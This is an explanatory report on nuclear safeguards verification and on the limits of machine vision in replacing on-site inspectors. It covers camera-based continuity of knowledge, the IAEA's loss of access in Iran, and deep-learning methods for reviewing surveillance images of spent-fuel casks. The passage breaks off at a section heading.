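# Machine vision in place of human inspectors at nuclear facilities: reliability, evasion and the limits of verification

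## What nuclear inspectors check and why they use cameras

Nuclear safeguards are the measures that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an organisation in the United Nations system, uses to check that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons. The European Union's nuclear authority, Euratom, also runs its own checks in member states. Inspectors travel to reactors, fuel plants and stores, count and measure the material there, and compare what they find with what the state declared. Between visits, the IAEA relies on seals and on cameras that photograph the places where material might move. Inspectors used to search those pictures by eye, but software now does part of the searching, and some researchers want to verify with no inspectors on site.

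### What states agree to

Each state's safeguards obligations come from an agreement with the IAEA, and 191 states had one in force by June 2025, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Most are comprehensive safeguards agreements, which cover all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires every member that has renounced nuclear weapons to have a comprehensive agreement. India and Pakistan, which are outside the treaty, accept safeguards only on specified facilities and material. The five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognises volunteer selected facilities for safeguards.

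The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines diversion under comprehensive safeguards agreements as removing nuclear material from peaceful activities for weapons "or for purposes unknown", so the agency need not show what the material was for. The glossary uses a separate term, misuse, for running a declared facility in an undeclared way. Its example is a reactor operator who secretly inserts extra uranium, irradiates it to make plutonium, and then removes it.

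Under comprehensive agreements, inspectors had concentrated on what states declared. The weakness of this approach became obvious when undeclared material and activities were found in some states that had signed such agreements. In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to strengthen the system, which led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that adopts the protocol provides more information, for instance on its uranium mines, and gives inspectors access to more places, so they can check whether its declaration is complete as well as correct. By June 2025, 144 states had adopted the protocol.

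The protocol affects how broad a safeguards conclusion the IAEA can draw for each state at the end of the year. Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news report on the agency's statement for 2025, counts 138 states with both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities in 75 of them. For the other 63, it could draw that conclusion only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether there was anything undeclared. Cameras help the IAEA check declared material, but there are none at plants it has not been told about.

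How intensively inspectors check nuclear material depends on two thresholds, one for quantity and one for time. The first, called a significant quantity, is roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. The IAEA sets it at 8 kg for plutonium and at 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. The second is the time within which the agency aims to detect a diversion. A November 2025 IAEA report on Iran gives this goal as one month for one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to complete each possible route to weapon material, and it checks shorter routes and more sensitive material more often and more intensively.

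Early detection is meant to deter diversion. According to the glossary, deterrence is expected to increase with the IAEA's ability to detect, though the effect is "essentially non-quantifiable". Because of the time limit, even a perfect camera recording of a diversion fails to meet the goal if nobody examines it for half a year.

### What inspectors do on site

*Artificial Intelligence, Machine Learning and Robotics to Support International Nuclear Safeguards* (Smartt, Dorawa and colleagues, 2024) lists the tasks that recur across facilities. Inspectors audit records, count items, take measurements and samples, examine seals, maintain their own equipment, confirm the plant's design, review surveillance footage, and watch for anything unusual. The team, at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, drew on IAEA documents and interviews with former inspectors.

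Inspections centre on accounting for nuclear material, and an older survey of inspection equipment in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International describes three levels of rigour. Inspectors count fuel assemblies or containers to see whether whole items are missing. To check whether part of an item is missing, they weigh it or measure the neutrons or gamma rays it emits, which gives the amount of nuclear material to within about 1–10%. To detect small, systematic shortfalls, they take samples for chemical and physical analysis in a laboratory, which narrows the uncertainty to about 0.1–1%. Inspectors also wipe surfaces to collect dust, since single particles can carry traces of past work with nuclear material.

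To confirm the design, inspectors walk through the plant with the state's description of it and check that the building matches and that nobody has altered it for some other use. Under the Additional Protocol, they can also request complementary access, which is entry to places beyond those the comprehensive agreement covers. Much of the work is physical. Foro Nuclear's *The work of nuclear safeguards inspectors* describes inspectors spending four to six hours in protective clothing, carrying tools and instruments that can weigh up to 15 kg.

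Footage is the only item on the list that an inspector can review away from the facility. The cameras run around the clock, and Wagman and Nicula-Golovei explain in *The Evolution of Safeguards Technology* that their purpose is to let inspectors verify that nobody had undeclared access to the material or misused the facility. Cameras are most useful for slow operations. Refuelling a light-water reactor, the most common type of power reactor, can take weeks, so the IAEA records it with cameras and radiation detectors instead of keeping an inspector there.

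### One cask, from pool to dry storage

Spent fuel contains plutonium and stays under safeguards for decades. When fuel assemblies come out of a reactor, they go into a deep pool of water, which cools them and shields people from their radiation. Years later, the operator may load them into a heavy shielded container called a cask and move it to a dry store.

Inspectors can measure the fuel while it is in the pool. They count the assemblies and look for Cherenkov light, a glow that the fuel's radiation produces in water. From directly overhead, an ultraviolet-sensitive viewer shows bright regions next to the fuel rods of an irradiated assembly, but not in a dummy. A floating robot, which the IAEA has now authorised, can carry out this check. If the fuel is old and its glow is faint, or if the water is murky, inspectors lower a gamma-ray detector instead. For fuel that has cooled for more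 than four years, they use it to look for caesium-137, a fission product, and compare the signal above an assembly with the signal above the gap beside it.

Once the fuel is dry and sealed in a cask, there is no water to glow, and the cask's walls block most of the radiation that a detector would use. To repeat the pool measurement, the operator would have to take the cask back and open it, which is slow, expensive and adds to workers' radiation exposure. The IAEA therefore tries hard to avoid repeating the measurement by maintaining continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record from the last good measurement onwards.

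The camera covers the time between that measurement and the sealing of the cask. Its pictures should show the cask entering the pool, the lid going on, and the cask leaving by the expected route, with no second container making the same trip. Nuclear Engineering International describes electronic seals that the facility's own staff can attach in view of a surveillance camera, so no inspector has to be present for that step either.

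After that, inspectors rely mainly on the seal, which can show that someone has been in the cask but cannot keep anyone out. With the traditional metal seal, Smartt and colleagues explain, an inspector checks the seal and container numbers against a list, looks for signs of tampering, and tugs on the wire. Inspectors remove a few seals, selected statistically, for examination at headquarters. Newer designs let the inspector verify the seal on the spot. In either case, the inspector must also examine the container and the wire, because the seal can remain intact even if someone cuts a hole in the side of the cask.

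In the store, cameras can supplement the seals by watching the hall. The IAEA recently approved a dual arrangement for a dry store in Brazil, in which independent measures cover the same material so that the record continues if one fails. Some stores have a laser curtain, which detects anyone or anything entering a defined area, so inspectors do not have to seal each cask separately. By the end of 2024, the agency had installed laser curtains at five facilities in four states.

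Continuity of knowledge carries the pool measurement forward, including any errors, and is only as reliable as the weakest interval in the record. If a seal is broken and the camera wasn't recording that week, inspectors have to measure again. The IAEA calls continuity of knowledge "the ultimate assurance" against diversion on one of its public pages, which seems too strong.

Iran is a current example of a gap in inspectors' records of nuclear material. After US and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites in 2025, inspectors lost access to the enriched uranium they had verified earlier, and by July of that year the IAEA was telling Tehran that a new check was overdue. The agency estimated the stock before the conflict at 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60%. Kelly (2026) reports in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* that Iran has not told the IAEA how much survived or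 where it is. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said that inspectors on any visit would first check whether the seals on previously inspected material were intact and whether any of it was missing.

### Scale and staffing

The IAEA published detailed counts for 2021 and 2023. The newest figures, for 2025, cover fewer categories. They come from a video the agency showed at its safeguards symposium in November 2026, as reported in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

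| | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifications in the field | 3,042 | 3,136 | nearly 3,000 |
| Days in the field | 14,649 | 14,302 | – |
| Surveillance cameras | 1,378 | 1,376 | nearly 1,400 |
| Facilities monitored remotely | 148 | 165 | – |
| Seals verified | 27,900 | 26,000 | more than 24,000 |
| Commercial satellite images | 1,786 | 1,768 | more than 2,800 |
| Safeguards staff | 873 | 848 | – |

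The number of cameras has barely changed, but more facilities now send their data off-site, and the use of satellite images has grown more recently.

The IAEA's time on site looks short for the number of places it has to cover. In 2023 it had 1,367 nuclear facilities and other locations under safeguards, holding 235,939 significant quantities of material. It spent 14,302 days in the field that year, an average of between ten and eleven days per place. A reprocessing plant gets far more attention than a university laboratory, but at most sites no inspector is present on most days. Only some of the agency's staff are inspectors. According to an IAEA brochure, the core group is a little over 275 people, which works out at roughly fifty days each in the field per year.

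By 2025 the number of facilities and other locations had passed 1,400, according to Sada El-Balad. Massimo Aparo, who heads the IAEA's safeguards department, said when the IAEA released its findings for 2024 that the amount of material and the number of facilities were still rising and that "our workload will only keep growing". Smartt and colleagues give two reasons for the growing workload besides the number of facilities. Spent fuel and waste stay under safeguards for so long that the stock accumulates, and the job has moved from auditing towards investigation, which takes more time per question.

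Money is also a constraint. The IAEA wrote in its figures for 2018 that funding had not kept pace with demand. The regular safeguards budget later rose from €147 million in 2021 to €162 million in 2023, while the staff shrank by 25. In 2026 Aparo called the operating environment more financially strained than ever, according to Madden (2026) in *Viewpoint*. Madden is a safeguards evaluator at the agency, which has reasons to describe its budget as tight, but the staffing numbers are consistent with that description.

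The IAEA's growing workload has not led to more visits. When the agency revised its method for planning safeguards state by state, it found that the expected number of field activities stayed the same or fell for almost all states. It said greater use of advanced technology and better randomisation of inspections were key to making this work.

### What "replacing inspectors" can mean

People use the phrase for three quite different changes, and evidence for one is easily taken as evidence for another.

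Assisted review changes the least. Software selects the recorded images that may matter, and an inspector judges them. By mid-2025 the IAEA had authorised image analysis based on deep learning, the technique behind most current image recognition, at seven facilities in Canada, and had validated it for one in Japan. This saves inspectors hours of screen time but leaves the measurements, seals and visits unchanged. The same is true of the tool that Smartt and colleagues are building, a digital assistant on a phone, with a four-legged robot that can read seal numbers. They say it should complement inspectors and not replace them.

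Remote monitoring reduces travel. Cameras, radiation sensors and electronic seals send their data to headquarters or a regional office, so nobody has to collect it in person, and the IAEA learns early if a device is deteriorating. In Ukraine, these systems have helped to preserve continuity of knowledge at facilities that inspectors had trouble reaching because of the war, and the country's central dry store for spent fuel relies on unattended monitoring with remote transmission. The IAEA reports that its surveillance, sealing and measurement systems were available more than 99.9% of the time. That figure compares system failures with system uses, so it measures the reliability of the hardware but not whether anyone would spot a diversion in the data. Remote monitoring also requires the state's permission and people to install the equipment, repair it and make the measurements that the monitoring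 record keeps valid.

Verification with no inspectors on site, for which some proposals would rely on satellites, would need another way to weigh material, take samples, wipe surfaces for dust, walk through a plant to check it against its design, and enter buildings that the state had not declared. The Ukrainian and Canadian experience offers little guidance here, because inspectors in both countries still do this work and the cameras cover the time between their visits.

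## What camera images can and cannot establish

Even if software recognised every object in every surveillance picture, inspectors would know only what had been visible in the camera's field of view while it was running. A month of pictures of a spent-fuel pool showing no cask supports the claim that no cask crossed that part of the hall during that month. The IAEA has to reach a much broader conclusion, that the state diverted no nuclear material, and pictures alone are not enough to support it.

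### From "no cask left" to "no diversion"

The table widens the claim one step at a time. Each claim depends on the premise beside it and on all the premises above.

| Claim | Extra premise | What supports the premise |
|---|---|---|
| No cask appears in the pictures | The reviewer, or the software, missed no cask | Surveillance review |
| No cask left the pool area | The pictures are genuine, the camera ran throughout, and its view takes in every exit large enough for a cask | Data authentication, equipment logs, checks of the building against its design |
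| No spent fuel left the pool area | Spent fuel can leave only in a cask | Design checks, radiation detectors at smaller exits |
| The declared fuel is still in the pool | The fuel was there when the interval began | Counting, Cherenkov viewing, gamma-ray measurement |
| The state diverted no declared material | The same holds everywhere else the state has declared, and shipments match receipts | Accounting records, inspections, seals |
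| The state diverted no material | The state has no material that it failed to declare | Access to other locations, environmental samples, satellite images |

Perfect image recognition would guarantee the premise in the top row but would not affect the other five. In a hypothetical example where each of the six premises had a 2% chance of being false, the chance that at least one was false could be as high as 12%. Perfect recognition would lower that maximum to 10%.

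How strongly an absence of casks in the images suggests that no nuclear material has left depends on the type of material. Spent fuel is so radioactive that anyone moving a whole assembly needs heavy shielding, so it is reasonable to assume that it leaves only in a cask. Fresh uranium fuel needs no such shielding and could leave in an ordinary crate, so a month without casks would reveal little about it. Images are harder to interpret when an operator is loading casks every week. They show the number of casks and the times, and inspectors have to compare these with the operator's declarations and with measurements of what went into each cask.

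Camera images are better for raising a suspicion than for ruling one out. A single frame of an undeclared cask by the door is enough to start an inquiry, even if the camera was off for most of the week. To establish that no cask left, the agency needs footage of every exit for the whole week.

### What the pictures leave open

A closed cask looks the same whether it holds spent fuel or dummy assemblies. Similarly, a picture of a cylinder of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process, does not show how enriched the uranium is. Inspectors use radiation measurements, samples and seals for what images cannot show, and they depend on the operator's figures where they have not yet measured. For example, they had verified 432.9 kg of Iran's estimated 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (February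 2026). The agency based the full estimate on Iran's information, its own earlier checks and the plants' past operating records.

Cameras also miss material that moves outside their view. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the IAEA used cameras and seals to monitor the machines with which Iran made rotor tubes and bellows, two parts of a centrifuge. This let the agency check what those machines were producing, but the cameras would not have shown a second set of machines in another workshop. Radiation detectors and seals on doors and containers cover some of the space between cameras. Inspectors also have to walk through the building to find the exits.

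To put cameras in the right places, the IAEA needs to know about a plant before it starts up. The original rule required a state to submit the design of a new facility no later than about 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive. A stricter version, modified Code 3.1, requires the information as soon as the state decides to build. Iran stopped applying the stricter version in February 2021 and has since announced new reactors for which the IAEA has received no early design information.

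Satellite images cover a wider area, but they mostly show roofs, roads and tunnel entrances. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that the agency judged from commercial images that Iran's heavy water plant had been running before the attacks of June 2025 and had stopped afterwards. The agency also established that the above-ground part of a pilot enrichment plant at Natanz was gone. It was more cautious about Fordow, which is deep underground, and wrote only that it expected "very significant damage". According to the report, the agency did not know the operating conditions at any of the enrichment plants or the status of the nuclear material inside.

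Secret sites have no surveillance cameras. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (May 2025) covers three such sites, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. The agency assessed that they had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme until the early 2000s, and found that Iran had given no technically credible explanation for the material and activities there. Satellite images can help analysts identify places worth visiting, although a state can build decoys to mislead them. Inspectors need complementary access and environmental samples to find out what went on inside, and they have had no complementary access in Iran since February 2021. The IAEA says that until Iran applies the Additional Protocol, the agency cannot give credible assurance that nothing there is undeclared.

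On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, but the agency still does not know exactly where it is. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the agency cancelled when the attacks began. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that diplomats suspect the plant is in the tunnels at Isfahan. Satellite images have recorded vehicles near those tunnels, but they cannot establish whether the plant contains nuclear material.

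Camera images can also leave the purpose of an activity unclear. In February 2026, the IAEA wrote to Iran about regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to up to 60%. Iran could have been removing the uranium, clearing rubble or blocking the entrance against another attack, and a sharper picture of the same vehicles might not have shown which. The agency asked for access to verify the inventory. It also observed activity at Natanz and Fordow, and reported that it could not confirm the "nature and purpose" of the activity without access.

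The same difficulty arises indoors on a smaller scale. If a camera records a crane lifting a cask and setting it down again, the operator may have been testing the crane. Inspectors ask the staff and check their answers against the operating log. They only have to find out whether the event was part of a declared operation, not prove that anyone intended to make a weapon. Answers help only if inspectors can test them. *Cameras disabled, inspectors blocked* (2026), a CNN report republished by Egypt Independent, quotes an anonymous former US diplomat who said Iran had offered the agency information that was "laughably not true or plausible".

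The gaps in what cameras can establish seem to be no reason to distrust them as the IAEA uses them, because it combines them with other checks. Wagman and Nicula-Golovei write that safeguards are based on information from states, inspections and other relevant information, and that satellite images complement what states provide. The camera at the pool only has to cover the time between two other checks, a task that suits pictures well. The gaps do count against any plan that keeps the cameras and drops the measurements, samples and visits. Combining measures also has a limit, because nearly all of them need the state's permission.

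### Consent, and the case of Iran

Iran once accepted more monitoring than any other country. The 2015 deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), provided for seals, cameras, sensors, daily inspections and a procedure for investigating suspected secret sites. It took effect in January 2016. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, and a year later Iran began to abandon its own commitments step by step. By 23 February 2021 it had stopped applying all of them, along with the Additional Protocol.

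In June 2022, Iran removed all the surveillance and monitoring equipment that the IAEA had installed for the nuclear deal. The IAEA says it lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate as a result, and that this knowledge cannot be restored. CNN, drawing on former officials and more than a decade of UN documents, describes a wider pattern of obstruction that included "excessively invasive physical searches" of inspectors.

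The agency still kept track of the enriched uranium at that point. Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement remained in force, and inspectors continued to visit the enrichment plants for another three years, including Fordow on 10 June 2025 and the Natanz pilot plant on 11 June. But they had had no access to the centrifuge workshops since February 2021, so nothing replaced the cameras there once they were gone. This comparison is probably the best evidence in the Iranian case for what visits add, though it is imperfect because centrifuge parts are easier to make in secret than enriched uranium.

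Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its verification work at once and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr power plant in late August, and in September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for further inspections. Iran declared that agreement void on 20 November, but by late February 2026 it had admitted inspectors at least once to every facility that had not been hit, except a power plant in early construction that held no nuclear material. It had not admitted them to any of the facilities that were hit.

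On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the inspections stopped once more. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), dated 4 June, records only one inspection after the attack, at Bushehr in early June. On 9 September, the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council, with Russia, China and Niger against. Inspectors visited Bushehr again in September but had no access to other facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

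Iran told the IAEA in February 2026 that the attacks and continuing threats made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that by November Iran was arguing that it had no obligation to accept full monitoring while the United States threatened to attack. Iran also accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' authority as legal cover for their strikes, which had twice followed IAEA findings. The IAEA maintains that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

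Whatever the legal merits, a state that fears being bombed has a motive to keep out cameras as well as people. The Iranian case therefore gives little reason to prefer inspectors to cameras in general, because both need permission to enter and both lost it. Satellites needed no permission and went on producing images throughout. In March 2026 the IAEA used them to confirm damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz and to a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor. Satellite images are clearly better than nothing, but they did not show the agency where the uranium was.

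### Why a lost record is hard to rebuild

After a gap, the IAEA needs a new measurement to start from. It has asked Iran to report on the condition of the facilities that were attacked and on the material that was in them. The two sides would then discuss how inspectors could check the report, and the inspectors would have to go in and measure. Iran can hold up the process at any of these stages, and by June 2026 it had not supplied the report.

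The prospects differ between uranium and centrifuges. Inspectors can weigh and measure the uranium again if they can find it. If they found all 440.9 kg and the measurements agreed with the old ones, most of the doubt about that material would go. If they found 400 kg, they would have to work out whether the rest was under rubble, had leaked from damaged cylinders or was somewhere else. Bombing gives a state an innocent, hard-to-check explanation for missing material. At 60% enrichment, the stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven of the IAEA's significant quantities, so a discrepancy of a tenth could be enough for a weapon.

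For centrifuges, inspectors have no earlier total to compare with. They could count every machine that Iran showed them and still not know how many it had built since they lost access to the workshops. They would need to reconstruct several years of production from purchase records, leftover parts and interviews, and most of that evidence would come from Iran. This is presumably why the IAEA calls the loss permanent for centrifuges but asks for urgent verification of uranium.

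Radioactive decay is predictable, so the IAEA can use an old measurement to estimate the current radioactivity of fuel without access to it. In September 2025, it calculated that every irradiated fuel element from the Tehran research reactor, except for two assemblies, would give a dose of at least 1 rem per hour at a distance of one metre. The calculation does not show whether anyone has moved the fuel.

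As a result, the IAEA could not draw any safeguards conclusion for 2025 about material previously declared at several Iranian facilities, as the EU (2026) noted in a statement to the agency's board that June. The IAEA lacked the evidence to rule out that Iran had taken the uranium for a weapon, but it did not claim that Iran had done so. By mid-November 2026, 17 months had passed since the first attacks, although the goal is to detect any diversion within one month. In its November report, the agency again said that it could not conclude that there had been no diversion. Besides the 440.9 kg, it could not locate 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium.

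Ukraine had a better result for the same year, although war also kept inspectors away from some of its material. According to the EU, the IAEA could not draw its broader conclusion, which also covers undeclared material, but it did draw a conclusion about Ukraine's declared material and found no indication of a proliferation concern. The government has continued to cooperate despite the war, and inspectors could continue their work at many sites.

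## How software reviews surveillance images

The amount of surveillance footage makes it easy to miss a cask. *Tracking Nuclear Material at Low Frame Rate and Numerous False Detections*, by Lombardi and Versino, describes Euratom's task in 2007, when about 200 inspectors covered more than 1,000 sites. Each camera took a picture every three to ten minutes. About 20,000 pictures had accumulated by the time of review, covering between six weeks and four and a half months, and fewer than 1% were relevant to safeguards. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, puts the share below 0.01%, or fewer than two pictures in 20,000.

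Inspectors told a US research team that footage of spent fuel being transferred from the pool to dry storage is among the slowest to review. Cui, Gastelum and colleagues (2018) explain in *Using Deep Machine Learning to Conduct Object-Based Identification and Motion Detection* that this is because moving a single cask can take one to two weeks, during which people, cranes and other containers keep crossing the picture and the cask passes from one camera's view into another's.

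Lombardi and Versino divide a cask's trip into six events. The cask comes in through a hatch, stops in a decontamination area and goes to the pool, then returns to the decontamination area and leaves through the hatch. The inspector's report must include a picture of the cask at each of the three places on the way in and on the way out. The methods below are all meant to find those six pictures among the 20,000.

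### Scene-change detection

The oldest method compares each picture with the one before it. The inspector first draws outlines, known as areas of interest, around the hatch, the decontamination area and the pool. The software measures how much the pixels inside each outline have changed. If the change exceeds a threshold, the software adds the picture to a list and labels it with that area. When the cask arrives between pictures 582 and 583, the pixels at the hatch change, so the software lists picture 583 with the label "hatch". Two pictures later the cask reaches the decontamination area, and the software lists picture 585 with the label for that area.

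This calculation can't distinguish a cask from other things that can change the pixels just as much, such as a crane, a trolley, a passer-by, a shadow or a lamp switching on. In a real review that Lombardi and Versino reconstructed, several pictures around the cask's arrival triggered all three areas at once. The cask caused only two of the labels, "hatch" in picture 583 and "decontamination" in picture 585.

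The filter typically cut 20,000 pictures to 2,000. With the thresholds low enough to miss no relevant event, over 95% of the alarms were false, so fewer than 100 of the 2,000 pictures were useful. Inspectors could raise the thresholds to shorten the list, but they would risk missing the cask, which may appear in a given spot only once when the camera takes one picture every few minutes.

Areas of interest also shorten the list, but the Joint Research Centre points out that they suit regular operations and can miss irregular ones, which may happen elsewhere in the picture. Its VideoZoom software therefore looks for changes across the whole image. This finds too many changes to view one by one, so the software condenses them into four layers of summaries. The reviewer zooms in on whatever looks odd until the original pictures play as a video.

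Lombardi and Versino tried to use timing to shorten the list instead. Their program, a hidden semi-Markov model, represents the plant as a set of possible states, such as "one cask in the pool", and gives each state a probability distribution for how long it lasts. The number of states rises from six for one cask with six stages to 168 for three casks at once. In their example, the cask stays in the pool for 187 picture intervals on average, with a standard deviation of 18. Once the inspector has confirmed the cask's arrival at the pool, the program proposes the listed picture that best fits a departure about 187 intervals later. If the inspector rejects it, the program proposes the next most likely picture.

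The durations come from earlier inspection reports, so inspectors have no extra work. But the method's designers acknowledge that if the inspector overlooks an event and the remaining events still form a plausible sequence, the program does not detect the error and can no longer guarantee that nothing is missed. The predictions also rest on the plant's routine, which is a problem for safeguards because a secret extra trip at an unusual hour would land near the bottom of the queue. An inspector who reviewed the entire queue would still find it, but would save no time.

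### Object detection

Object detectors locate the cask itself. Most have been convolutional neural networks. A convolution slides a small grid of numbers across the picture and gives a high value wherever the pixels underneath match a pattern, such as a vertical edge. A second layer combines the first layer's output to detect groups of edges, such as a curved rim, and further layers detect larger shapes. Engineers used to design these patterns by hand. Now people draw boxes around casks in example pictures, and a training algorithm adjusts the numbers until the network's boxes match theirs.

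Earlier detectors picked out thousands of regions that might contain an object, then ran a neural network on each. YOLO, short for "You Only Look Once", processes the whole picture in one pass and outputs the position and size of a box around each object, with a score for each kind of object. In picture 583 it should put a box around the cask at the hatch, with a high score for "cask". A shadow at the pool should get no box, however many pixels it changes. Because the detector covers the whole image, a cask on an unexpected route would count as much as one on the usual route. However, it only finds the kinds of object in its training data, so a container of some other shape could go past without an alarm.

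Training a network from scratch takes thousands to tens of thousands of labelled pictures, which are hard to collect when the pictures are confidential. Cui and colleagues, at the US government's Brookhaven and Sandia laboratories, used transfer learning to reduce the number they needed. They started from a YOLO network previously trained on everyday objects such as dogs, cars and plates. Its early layers already responded to edges and simple shapes, so the team only had to adjust the parts that distinguish one object from another.

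The IAEA saw a problem with letting outsiders train models on its footage, so the team staged its own. Brookhaven filmed a hall where workers repackage radioactive waste into 55-gallon drums. At Sandia, cranes moved white drums, which stood in for casks, in and out of a 7.6-metre-deep concrete vault that represented a spent-fuel pool. The team labelled about 650 photographs. At Brookhaven the detector reached a mean average precision of about 80%, and the researchers found that the score depended heavily on how precisely people had drawn the bounding boxes.

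Three years later the partners had real surveillance images. Thomas, Passerini and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review*, collected 2,384 pictures of spent-fuel casks from 23 cameras in five nuclear facilities. They trained YOLOv3 on about 1,900 of them and tested it on 475 others chosen at random. Its mean average precision was 92.9%, and models trained on fewer pictures did nearly as well.

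That measure combines precision, the share of the detector's boxes that are right, with recall, the share of real casks that it finds. A box counts as right if it overlaps enough with the one a person drew. To calculate the score, the researchers rank all the boxes by the detector's confidence and go down the list, noting the precision each time recall rises.

Suppose the test pictures contain four casks and the detector draws five boxes. The first, second and fourth boxes on the list are right, the third and fifth mark something else, and one cask gets no box. Recall is 25% after the first box and 50% after the second, with precision at 100% both times. After the fourth box, recall and precision are both 75%, and recall goes no higher. In the simplest version, average precision is the mean of 100%, 100%, 75% and, for the missed cask, zero, which is about 69%. This score is the area under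 the curve on a graph of precision against recall. Mean average precision is the average of such scores over all the kinds of object in the test.

A score of 92.9% summarises the detector's performance across all confidence thresholds, whereas an inspector has to choose one. It therefore does not mean that the detector found 92.9% of the casks.

### Recognising an activity

A single picture of a cask above the pool does not show whether the cask is going in or coming out. The difference matters for safeguards because the cask may be empty on one trip and full of spent fuel on the other. Scene-change detection does not distinguish the two events either, because both are labeled "pool".

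To tell a cask entering the pool from one leaving it, software has to use several pictures in order. The IAEA and the two laboratories trained a recurrent neural network for this, which processes the pictures one after another and carries a running summary from each to the next. Its output for the tenth picture therefore depends on the nine before it. If the cask is over the decontamination area, then over the pool and then out of sight, the sequence indicates an entry, and the reverse order indicates an exit. Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning Systems for Increased Safeguards Surveillance Review Productivity*, report that the network had some initial success in indicating when casks entered or left a pool in video clips.

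At the intervals used in practice, the camera can easily miss part of the sequence. If the crane takes four minutes to lower the cask and the camera takes a picture every ten minutes, there may be no picture of the cask on its way down. The network then has to infer the entry from the pictures taken before and after, much as an inspector would.

Activity recognition also needs labelled clips of each activity, which take more work to produce than boxes drawn on single pictures. *Safeguards-related event detection in surveillance video using semi-supervised learning approach* (Park, Won and Ahn, 2025) presents a model that could reduce this work through semi-supervised learning, in which people label only part of the footage and the algorithm also uses the rest.

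### Predicting the next picture

Every method described so far requires somebody to decide in advance what to look for, by drawing an outline or labelling casks. Anomaly detection avoids this by modelling what a camera normally records. Gastelum, Smith and Hamel (2019), in *Detecting Anomalies in Safeguards Surveillance Data*, tried it at Sandia with PredNet, a network that predicts the next picture from the previous ones. The software subtracts the real picture from the prediction and flags the picture for review if the difference is large.

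The network trains on unlabelled footage from one camera and learns what that camera normally shows. If the hall is usually still, the network will predict an image of a still hall. When a crane lowers a cask, the prediction will have a patch of large errors where the cask appears. The main attraction of this method is that it could in principle flag a diversion that nobody had thought of.

For the trial, Sandia set up two IAEA-type cameras in an irradiation facility and filmed staff moving containers according to a script. In a sequence of about 80 pictures, the error scores rose when a container went into the water, but also for the ripples it made, a group of people who gathered to watch, part of a crane that came into view, and the reflection of a strobe light. The first picture scored high because the network had no earlier ones to predict from. The team tried several ways to turn the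 errors into one number per picture, such as adding them, taking the largest error shared by at least five pixels, or counting the pixels above a threshold. All three responded to irrelevant events as well as to the container.

Gastelum and colleagues acknowledge that what is anomalous to PredNet may not be anomalous for safeguards, and suggest choosing the training footage carefully to define what is normal. The opposite error, in which PredNet treats a safeguards violation as normal, seems more serious. At a plant that moves casks every week, cask movements are part of the normal footage. PredNet would accurately predict an undeclared transfer that looked like the declared ones, and so give it a low anomaly score. To catch it, an inspector would need to compare the number of transfers with the operator's declaration, and an object detector is more useful for counting them.

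The researchers proposed combining the two methods, so that the software would look for anomalies around objects of interest. They also planned to test the software on longer intervals between pictures and on old footage played back in a loop. Longer intervals will probably make prediction harder, because people and cranes can be almost anywhere ten minutes later.

### The IAEA's system for CANDU reactors

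The IAEA first applied these methods to CANDU reactors, a Canadian heavy-water design. Operators refuel them while they run, so spent fuel comes out steadily and many casks have to move from the pools to dry storage. Thomas, Pollack and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System*, trained convolutional networks to identify these movements. They and a group of inspectors chose this task because the reviews were particularly burdensome.

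The 2018 plan had been for a detector light enough to run on an inspector's laptop. By 2021 the team had noticed that inspectors might have to wait a long time for the software to finish, and it proposed to process the images as they arrived at headquarters. The 2024 system works this way:

1. Cameras at the plant send their images to the IAEA.
2. Dedicated servers run the networks on them automatically.
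3. The results go into Next Generation Surveillance Review, the IAEA's review program, which flags the pictures where the networks found a cask movement.
4. The program can also create a draft report with the predefined activities already filled in.
5. An inspector opens the flagged events, interprets them and completes the report.

In the earlier cask example, the inspector would start the review with the flags and perhaps a partly written report. The draft saves typing, but it would omit any movement that the networks missed.

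Thomas and colleagues describe the networks' detection accuracy in tests as "far superior" to that of the usual motion detection. If they mean fewer false alarms, motion detection is easy to improve on, since more than 95% of Euratom's alarms were false when inspectors set the thresholds to miss nothing. Missing fewer casks as well would be a greater achievement. The seven Canadian facilities where the IAEA had authorised deep learning by mid-2025 presumably use this system or a successor.

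### The European Commission's tool

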